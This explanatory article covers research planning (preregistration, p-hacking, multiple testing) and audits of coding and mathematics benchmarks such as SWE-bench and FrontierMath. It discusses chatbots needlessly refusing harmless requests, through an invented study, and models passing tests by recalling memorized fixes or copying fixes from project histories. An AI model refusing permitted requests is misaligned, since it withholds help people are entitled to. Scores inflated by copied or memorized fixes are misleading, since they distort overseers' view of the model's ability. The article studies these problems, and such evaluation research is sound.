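# How research plans specify datasets, threat models and metrics before AI experiments

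## What a research plan settles before an experiment

A research plan records the question, data, threat model, metric and analysis that researchers choose before they run an experiment. In AI research, the experiment usually tests a model. Researchers give it tasks or requests, score the replies and report a number. That number depends on the model, but also on which tasks the researchers picked, what they counted as success and what they compared the model with. Most of these choices have more than one defensible answer. Researchers who make them after seeing the scores can end up with a finding that a fresh experiment would not reproduce, often without feeling that they did anything wrong.

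A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, and with what goal, knowledge, resources and access. A metric is the rule that turns an experiment's raw outcomes into the reported number. Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from medicine and psychology, where the question of what to settle before an experiment came up earlier than in machine learning.

### A plan for one small study

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its new training method makes a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests. Chatbots that refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones. For example, a user who asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer may get a warning about violence. The study and all its results below are invented. Its plan could look like this.

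| Field | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The chatbot with the new training refuses a smaller share of harmless requests than the chatbot with the old training |
| Dataset and sampling | 1,000 requests, a random draw from one month of user logs, each of which at least two of three annotators judged harmless |
| Threat model | A person without technical skill who wants harmful instructions, has ordinary chat access and asks once in plain words; 500 harmful requests stand in for this person |
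| Metric | Share of requests refused; a human reader counts a reply as a refusal if it withholds the help the user asked for |
| Comparison | The same base model with the old training, on the same data and settings |
| Sample size | All 1,000 requests, once to each chatbot, with no look at the results on the way |
| Exclusions | Only requests to which a chatbot returned an empty reply |
| Analysis | One test at the 5% level, on the requests that one chatbot refused and the other answered |
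| Result against the hypothesis | A fall of less than 2 percentage points, or one that fails the test |

*Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical ML Research* (Vranješ and Niggemann, 2024) formalizes the core of such a plan. A hypothesis relates what researchers vary (here the training method), hold constant (the base model and settings) and measure (refusals), and it must be possible for the results to prove it wrong. The paper's checklist also includes baselines, several datasets, repeated runs and a statistical test, but not exclusions or a threat model. In a sample of papers from a large 2023 AI conference, Vranješ and Niggemann found eleven sound experimental practices, but no single paper used all of them.

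When the laboratory runs its study, the old chatbot refuses 100 of the 1,000 harmless requests and the new one refuses 60, a fall from 10% to 6%. Only the old chatbot refused 70 of the requests, and only the new one refused 30. If the training made no difference, those 100 requests should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so the result is consistent with the hypothesis.

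With a sample of 100 requests and the same rates, the split would be 7 to 3. Chance produces a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the laboratory would have learned very little.

If the laboratory had instead used harmless requests that its staff wrote to sound dangerous, the old chatbot might have refused 40% of them and the new one 20%. The headline "Halves needless refusals" would be accurate for that dataset, but an ordinary user would learn almost nothing from it about how often refusals get in the way. The sample from the logs does measure that. The choice of comparison can also mislead. If the laboratory compared the new chatbot with last year's, which had a smaller base model and less training data, it could not tell which of the three changes had reduced refusals.

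Excluding data can decide an experiment's result. Suppose the annotators split two to one on whether 100 of the requests were harmless, and the old chatbot refused 55 of these and the new one 17. If the researchers drop these 100 requests, 900 remain, of which the old chatbot refused 45 and the new one 43, so the difference almost disappears. Researchers could reasonably keep the disputed requests, since needless refusals happen on borderline wording, or drop them, since a refusal is hardly a mistake if people cannot agree that the request was harmless.

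Although the hypothesis concerns harmless requests, the study needs a threat model because a training method that reduces refusals of harmless requests may also reduce refusals of harmful ones. If both chatbots refuse 490 of the 500 harmful requests, the laboratory can report fewer needless refusals with no visible loss of safety. But if the threat model allows an attacker ten rewordings of each request, the old chatbot might comply with 50 requests and the new one with 150. The drop in needless refusals would then no longer seem worth the loss of safety.

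A metric has construct validity to the extent that it measures the property it is said to measure. Reading 2,000 replies is slow, so the laboratory might have a program count every reply that contains "I'm sorry" or "I can't" as a refusal. Suppose the new training mainly taught the chatbot to refuse by politely changing the subject instead of apologising. The program would report that refusals fell from 10% to 3%, while human readers would find 10% both times. The program's count is perfectly repeatable, but it has poor construct validity because it measures apology rather than refusal, and a larger sample would not fix this.

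Writing down the 2-point minimum in the last row of the table stops a laboratory from later announcing a significant improvement when the change is too small to support its hypothesis. With 10,000 requests, a fall from 10% to 9% would easily pass the statistical test, but the laboratory would have to count it against the hypothesis because it is less than 2 points.

### Why the plan has to come first

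A competent researcher could defend any of the alternatives above, so the timing of the choice matters. When no real effect exists, a test at the 5% level gives a significant result one time in twenty. That error rate holds only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, gave the name "researcher degrees of freedom" to the defensible design and analysis decisions that a researcher can still change after seeing results. Their example was the rule for discarding slow reaction times. In roughly 30 articles from a single journal, they found that some researchers used fixed cut-offs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, while others used percentages or standard deviations. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify any of them. Simmons and colleagues blamed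 ambiguity combined with the wish for a result, and said explicitly that they did not blame malice.

They also ran an experiment to show how far this can go. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their date of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. The conclusion was impossible, because a song cannot change a listener's age, even though the participants were real and the statistical method was legitimate.

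Two kinds of misuse are p-hacking and hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) defines p-hacking broadly, as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. Usually the researcher varies an analysis until it gives the wanted result and reports only that version. HARKing means presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as though it had come first. In the invented study, a p-hacker would keep the claim about harmless requests and try new exclusion rules until the test gave a significant result, while a HARKer would notice that refusals fell only for medical questions and write a paper about medical questions instead. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* adds that HARKing can happen unintentionally through hindsight bias, when a researcher who has seen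 the result sincerely remembers having expected it.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes machine learning researchers who try various ideas on a benchmark and publish the most promising, or who choose the metric or dataset after running the experiments. Language models add further choices, such as how to word the prompt.

### How fast false positives add up

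The size of the problem is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Let there be no real effect, and let researchers run *k* independent tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. All of them find nothing with probability 0.95^*k*, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^*k*.

| Number of independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
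|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

If the laboratory sorted its requests into twenty topics and tested each separately at the 5% level, nearly two in three studies of a training method that had no effect would show a significant difference on at least one topic, in one direction or the other. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A difference on any one topic would then have to be significant at the 0.25% level.

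Real analyses are seldom independent. Three ways of scoring refusals all use the same replies, and a test that includes the disputed requests shares most of its data with one that excludes them. If the new chatbot happens to get an easy set of requests, all of these analyses will overstate its performance. False positives therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of getting at least one is lower than the formula gives. Twenty perfectly correlated tests would have the same 5% chance of producing a false positive as a single test.

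Bishop (2023), in *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies*, sets out a way to put a number on this. From the table of correlations between *N* outcomes one computes *N* eigenvalues, which show how far the outcomes vary together, and takes their variance *V*. The effective number of tests is then

1 + (*N* − 1)(1 − *V*/*N*).

For six uncorrelated outcomes, the eigenvalues have a variance of 0, so the outcomes count as six tests, with a 26.5% chance of a false positive. Six outcomes that all correlate at 0.8 have one eigenvalue of 5 and five of 0.2. The variance of these eigenvalues is 3.84, so the outcomes count as 2.8 tests. Putting 2.8 into the earlier formula gives a false-positive chance of roughly 13%, well over twice the nominal rate. The correction is also milder, with a significance threshold of 1.8% for each outcome instead of 0.8% under Bonferroni.

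In simulations by Stefan and Schönbrodt, testing ten uncorrelated outcomes when there was no effect produced a false positive about 40% of the time, which matches the arithmetic. The rate fell as the outcomes became more correlated. Larger samples did not lower the rate, because each outcome tested still carries its own chance of a false positive.

Correlation between outcomes offers less protection against false positives when researchers can make other choices too. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples with no real effect and measured how often four common choices produced false positives. Choosing between two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average, gave a rate of 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group if the first test was not significant gave 7.7%, choosing whether to control for gender gave 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three conditions gave 12.6%. Allowing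 all four raised the rate to 60.7%, because three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four ways of handling the conditions allow as many as 72 analyses of one dataset.

Looking at the data early is the liberty whose risk researchers most easily underestimate. In the same simulations, a researcher who started with 10 observations per group, tested after each additional one, and stopped on reaching either significance or 50 observations per group found a false effect 22% of the time. The laboratory's plan therefore rules out looking at the data before collection ends.

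### From trial registries to the replication crisis

Clinical medicine built public registries for study plans. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, reported that ClinicalTrials.gov, where trials in the United States must register, listed about 300,000 trials across 208 countries. The central entry in a plan is the primary endpoint, the one outcome named in advance as the test of the study's main question. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and days in hospital, and if improvement in any one of them counts as success, the drug has four chances to look effective. *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance* therefore recommends basing a trial's conclusion on its primary outcome and registering the protocol, preferably before any patient is randomised.

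Researchers do not always follow a plan they have registered, but the plan lets outsiders find what changed. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments. In that analysis, 46.8% of the publications had made a major change to their outcomes since the protocol.

Psychologists turned to research planning after embarrassments in their own field. In 2011 Daryl Bem published nine experiments that appeared to show people sensing future events, and independent teams failed to replicate them. Around the same time, Diederik Stapel admitted to fabricating data. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* lists both among the events that set off the discipline's "replication crisis". A research plan would not have prevented Stapel's fraud. Bem's experiments were more troubling for method because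 critics traced such results to ordinary flexibility in design and analysis.

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals to see how many published results would hold up. Before running its study, each team chose one key result, wrote a protocol and analysis plan, sent the protocol to the original researchers for review and registered it publicly. Of the 97 original studies that had reported a significant result, 35 (36%) produced one again when repeated. The average effect fell by about half, from a correlation of 0.403 to 0.197.

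Chance in the replications cannot explain the gap. Their average power, meaning the chance that a study detects an effect if the effect is real, was 92%. If every original effect had been real and as large as first reported, about 89 of the 97 replications should have been significant. The other 62 findings are not necessarily false, because a replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original in some way that matters. Other measures also gave higher replication rates. 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval, and the replication teams judged 39% of the effects to have replicated.

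The figure also does not measure p-hacking. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that p-hacking makes researchers more likely to find real effects as well as imaginary ones. In its illustrative figures, p-hacking raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% and power from 20% to 40%. Suppose that one in five of the effects a field tests is real. Out of 1,000 studies, testing without p-hacking yields 40 true findings and 40 false ones, while p-hacking yields 80 of each. Half the significant results are false either way, so the replication rate barely moves. On this argument, weak studies of unlikely hypotheses could cause much of the low replicability even without p-hacking. That seems right for a literature as a whole, but in a single study of an effect that does not exist, p-hacking still doubles the risk of a false positive from the advertised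 5%.

### Preregistration, registered reports and exploratory work

Preregistration means depositing a time-stamped plan before the data are collected or seen. For a registered report, the journal also sends the plan to peer reviewers and, if they approve it, accepts the paper in principle before any results exist. *Replicability and Reproducibility in Comparative Psychology* notes that the journal cannot withdraw this acceptance because of the results, though it can still reject the paper on other grounds.

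Preregistration and registered reports protect against different things. Nobody has to review a preregistration, and a vague one rules out very little. "We will measure refusals and test for a difference" would leave nearly every row of the laboratory's table undecided. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* asks for plans that are specific, precise and comprehensive. In a registered report, reviewers can object to a poor metric while there is still time to change it, and researchers lose most of their reason to hunt for a positive result. Forde and Paganini cite a count of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, of which 61% published negative results. By contrast, 97% of findings in the psychology journals were positive, although researchers may well choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Machine learning tried registered reports at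 NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021.

AI researchers face an extra difficulty because they often use public benchmarks that predate the study. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* argues for registering the analysis anyway, to separate testing a hypothesis from searching for one. The protection is weaker than with new data, because the plan's time stamp shows only when the researchers filed it, not whether they had already looked at the data.

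A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, while an exploratory analysis looks for new hypotheses in the data. If the laboratory discovers while browsing its results that the new chatbot refuses far fewer medical questions, it should report this finding as exploratory and test it on a fresh sample. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* stresses that exploratory analysis is still valuable, since many important discoveries began as a pattern nobody was looking for. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* observes that the labels tend to merge the question of whether the hypothesis came before the data with the separate question of whether the researchers had planned the analysis, even though a team can have a firm prediction for years without planning how to test it.

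Some methodologists think registration is overemphasized. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference and can even harm it. The first claim is mathematically correct. A laboratory that tests twenty topics, reports all twenty and applies the Bonferroni correction has controlled its error rate, whether or not it registered a plan. Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as the remedy. Under their rules, authors decide beforehand when to stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and report results with and without exclusions. They conceded that these rules would not help against deliberate deception. A correction also requires the true number of tests, and readers normally have only the authors' word for that number unless they can check it against a public plan.

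A plan also commits researchers to one way of analyzing the data, which may be an unlucky choice. Bell and Kampman recommend adding a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results. The invented laboratory would then report the fall in refusals under both exclusion rules, which was 4 percentage points with the disputed requests and almost zero without them.

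## SWE-bench and the audits of its test problems

The laboratory in the invented study drew its requests from its own logs. Most teams that test AI models instead use a benchmark, a ready-made set of problems with a fixed scoring rule, so they adopt someone else's decisions about data and metric. SWE-bench became the standard benchmark for AI programming after 2023. Since then, several teams have audited its problems and found many where correct work is scored as wrong or wrong work as correct.

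### How merged fixes became test problems

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted problems closer to a programmer's daily work than the short exercises in earlier coding tests, so they built *SWE-bench* from problems on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Each project's repository holds its code and the history of changes. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue. A developer may answer with a pull request, which proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

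The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, including the web framework Django and the machine learning library scikit-learn. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 problems, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

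For each problem, a model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change, without seeing the tests. The patch succeeds only if all the tests for that problem pass. At least one of them failed before the original fix and passed after it. The others, typically about 50, passed both before and after the fix and are used to check whether the patch has broken something else. The metric is the share of problems resolved. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

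A SWE-bench score measures how often a model's patch passes the tests that developers of popular Python projects wrote for their own fixes. It is weaker evidence about performance in other programming languages, or on issues that developers fixed without adding a test, which the benchmark's filters removed. It also doesn't show whether a maintainer would want the patch.

Another weakness of the pass rule is that the developers wrote the tests for a particular fix, but the issue is the model's only description of what to fix. Jimenez and colleagues listed the freedom to solve a problem differently from the original developer as one of the benchmark's strengths, but none of their three filtering steps checked whether the tests would accept a different solution or whether the issue gave the answer away. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches by one early system,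 which found the complete solution in the issue text in 32.67% of cases. Another 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed.

### The human screening of 2024

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of an unfair test. A scikit-learn user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in the pull request discussion. A model that made the setting work would have fixed the problem the user reported but failed the test.

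To remove such problems, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench. Three developers read each problem and rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any problem that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including a few other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems. From the roughly 540 that remained, it picked 500, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could, and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

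GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. To check whether the new set was simply easier, OpenAI compared scores among problems of similar estimated difficulty. Scores rose there too, most clearly among the easier problems, so the screening seems to have removed impossible problems and not just hard ones. For two years, the version of the dataset that a research plan specified could therefore double a model's score.

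Both rating scales measured whether a problem was unfair to the model. *RoboBugBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for repairing robot software, criticises the screening for measuring only whether tests reject valid patches, not whether they accept bad ones. Developers could mention an easily gamed test in a free-text field but had no scale for rating it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed SWE-bench Verified and was confident that only 5% to 10% of its problems were flawed. It reasoned that maintainers had merged every fix and that three annotators had read every problem. The first reason is weak, because the maintainers' approval of one fix is little evidence that the tests would accept a different correct fix.

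### The 138 problems that o3 kept failing

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the problems were responsible. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the set 64 times and selected the 138 problems (27.6%) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

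The engineers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In about 49 of these, the tests require implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one fix to pylint, a program that checks Python code, introduced a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the test file imports it, so a correct patch that names the function differently fails. In another 26 or so, the tests check for features that the issue does not ask for. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The model is given only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven problems have other faults.

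Eighty-two problems are 16.4% of the 500, already well above Epoch AI's estimate. The true number may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. But the 59.4% rate can't be applied to those, since OpenAI chose the 138 it audited because o3 had trouble with them.

A flawed test rejects some correct solutions but accepts others. For example, a model passes the pylint problem if it happens to choose the name `get_annotation`. If models failed every flawed problem, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could solve only about 13 more. Scores above 83.6% are possible because models can pass some flawed problems, but near that level a lead of two points, or ten problems, may come from lucky guesses about names.

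A model's correct solution may also come from memory. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, and SWE-bench takes its problems from public code that AI companies commonly train on. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

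OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but no count of how many problems each model had memorized.

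Flawed tests make the effect of contamination worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix gains most when the issue description leaves out something the tests require. A rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 30 more problems solved, so memorizing a few dozen fixes could account for all of it, though the audit does not establish that it did. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability, and stopped reporting scores on it.

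### Checks by other researchers

OpenAI's models compete on this benchmark, so it could use an audit that finds fault with the test to excuse six months of slow progress. But OpenAI reported contamination in its own model as well as in its competitors'. Other teams have since tested most of its claims.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models remembered about the problems. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and noted when it supplied details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and could recall parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

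The team also tested whether memory raised scores. They reworded the issues, shuffled and rewrote parts of the code without changing what it did, and consistently renamed a project's files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most. To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues also disguised problems that dated from after the models' release. Scores on those problems held steady, although the models needed more steps, so part of the score on the older problems does seem to come from familiarity. The four models in the study included small, cheap ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, and the effect may differ in size for the strongest models.

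OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified focused on correct patches that fail the tests. Incorrect patches that pass inflate scores. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined three programming systems and found that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' full test suite. Another method showed that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the human fix, though such patches are not necessarily wrong.

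In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests. They looked for code that the existing tests never ran, generated plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. The leading system's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it fell from first place to fifth. But stricter tests can easily reject correct patches too. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team checked its tests before the main evaluation and found that in 53 of the 500 problems they were tied to peculiarities of the original fix. It revised or removed those tests, but the 19.78% figure still depends on how many others like them it missed.

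### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Programmers need code that a project will accept, and passing the tests is only a proxy for that. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how far the two differ. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would and did not know which patches came from a model.

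Because reviewers disagree about code, METR included 47 of the original human patches among the model patches that maintainers reviewed. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others had faults that the tests had missed, such as breaking code elsewhere or failing to fix the problem in the issue.

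METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt, while a human developer can revise after getting comments, and better instructions might have prevented much of the untidiness. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so later models may do better. The maintainers also reviewed the work without the automatic checks they normally rely on.

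In one of METR's side results, the maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed patch on only one problem. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, and METR did not choose them at random. The result appears to conflict with OpenAI's audit partly because the two organisations counted different things. OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct patch, among problems that o3 often failed, while METR counted acceptable patches that the tests had rejected. A patch that does not fix the bug fails whether or not the test is fair, so many tests can be flawed even when few acceptable patches are rejected. This difference matters more as models improve, because correct patches will make up a larger share of their remaining failures.

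### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), for which Scale AI had promised harder and more varied tasks from code that models had not seen. *SWE-Bench Pro Public* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public. The public tasks come from projects whose licences, such as the GPL, place conditions on reuse, which Scale AI expected to deter companies from training on the code. Where an issue was vague, human experts added the missing requirements instead of discarding it. These choices directly addressed the faults of the older sets, and OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination in the new one.

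*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault it found was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task required a wrong answer. The software's developers had written an "is not one of" operator that did the same as "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction.

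Over eight months the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to name lenient tests as a task's main fault.

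The table shows what the best scores would be if a model solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one.

| Dataset and audit | Flawed problems | Score from sound problems alone | Best score reported in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 200 of 731 (27.4%) | 72.6% | 80.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 249 of 731 (34.1%) | 65.9% | 80.3% |

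The leading model on SWE-bench Pro passed about 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since they accept incomplete fixes. Good guesses at unstated requirements probably explain more. A few models also copied fixes from the projects' histories, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. Much of the 57-point rise in eight months could still be real progress, but the scores can't be used to measure how much.

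Outside estimates vary with what counts as a fault. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) scored the tasks with a language model, reviewed the outcomes by hand and kept 461 of the 731, rejecting 37%. A commenter on the LessWrong post audited the whole set and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a repaired edition, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revised 102 of 119 publicly reported problem tasks, including 75 whose tests were too narrow. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the company Datacurve, which was promoting its own benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. All of these sources report faults, as OpenAI did, and the strictest estimate is higher than OpenAI's.

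### FrontierMath's corrected answers

SWE-bench reuses material that people wrote for another purpose, which could explain most of its faults. But errors also occur in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI for which more than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems whose answers a program can check (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Other experts reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity, but a second review of a random subsample still found errors in about one problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks. No model could solve more than 2% of the problems.

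In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. On 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

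The two error rates do not cover exactly the same problems, because Epoch AI kept adding problems after the first reviews. Even so, the 2024 reviewers probably missed many errors. When models fail 98% of the problems, an error in the answer key is hard to tell apart from a model's mistake. Reviewers have more reason to recheck the key once strong models repeatedly give the same answer and it differs from the key.

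FrontierMath was better protected against contamination than SWE-bench because its problems were kept private, though not from OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owns 300 of its problems and has seen the solutions to all but 50 of those, which Epoch AI withheld so that it could test models fairly.

### What a pilot could have caught

Finding out that a dataset has a serious problem takes little work. If 30% of tasks are broken, the chance that 20 random tasks are all sound is 0.7^20, less than one in a thousand. At the 16.4% rate found in SWE-bench Verified, the chance is about 3%. The LessWrong post reports its author's audit of 100 tasks, done with help from Claude. OpenAI could have commissioned a similar audit before recommending SWE-bench Pro to others.

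That arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise broken tasks. FrontierMath's experts often did not, and in SWE-bench Verified at least 82 flawed problems passed review by three developers each. A reviewer who reads a test next to the original fix can easily judge the test reasonable because the fix passes it. A better pilot would give a few developers only the issue, ask them to fix it, and run the hidden tests on their patches. The developers would almost certainly not have guessed scikit-learn's warning or SymPy's two unmentioned issues. In 2024, OpenAI's annotators rated tests and estimated how long a fix would take, but they did not have to write one.

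To detect lenient tests, the pilot needs deliberately wrong patches. Jimenez and colleagues could have known this in 2023, since research on automatic program repair had already shown that patches can pass tests by deleting functionality, as *RoboBugBench* notes.

A pilot cannot catch contamination that happens after a benchmark's release, but a research plan can provide for it. Jimenez and colleagues did so by noting that their method could collect new issues from after a model's training date. They also compared results on problems from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models, though scores were under 5%, so there were few successes that memorization could explain. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen the problems, but AI companies went on reporting scores on the same 500 problems for another year and a half.

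There is still a good case for releasing a benchmark early. Having three experts review each of 1,699 problems takes more than 5,000 reviews, which few university groups could pay for. Outsiders could check SWE-bench only because its creators had published it, and the models it helped to measure now make audits much cheaper. When the best model solves 2% of the problems, flaws in a sixth of the dataset rarely change anyone's conclusions. The flaws start to matter when scores approach the share of problems that are sound, so researchers could plan the expensive review for that point.

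Delays in fixing a benchmark harm whoever uses its scores in the meantime. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench as one measure of how well models act on their own in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. GPT-4o appeared half as capable on the unscreened set as on the screened one, and underestimating a model in this way could make a dangerous one look safe. Repairs also make old and new scores incomparable unless a benchmark's maintainers keep the versions separate. Epoch AI left the first version of FrontierMath available, listed how many problems it had changed, and rescored a selection of older models on the second version.

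## What 445 language-model benchmarks left undefined

Auditors could find faults in SWE-bench because programmers largely agree on what it means to fix a bug. Many other benchmarks are meant to measure something vaguer, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and checking the answer key cannot show whether the score captures it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) to find out how the benchmarks' creators defined what they were measuring, chose tasks, scored answers and justified their claims.

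### How the review chose and coded its benchmarks

The team began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" in the title or abstract. Many only reported scores on existing benchmarks, so the team used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to screen the titles and abstracts and discard papers that did not fit. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 articles and kept 445.

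To check the automated step, the team sorted 50 random articles by hand. Nine belonged in the review, and GPT-4o mini had discarded one of them. If it missed relevant articles at the same rate throughout, the review is missing about 55 benchmarks, though nine articles are too few to estimate the rate reliably. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified, so its percentages mainly describe academic work.

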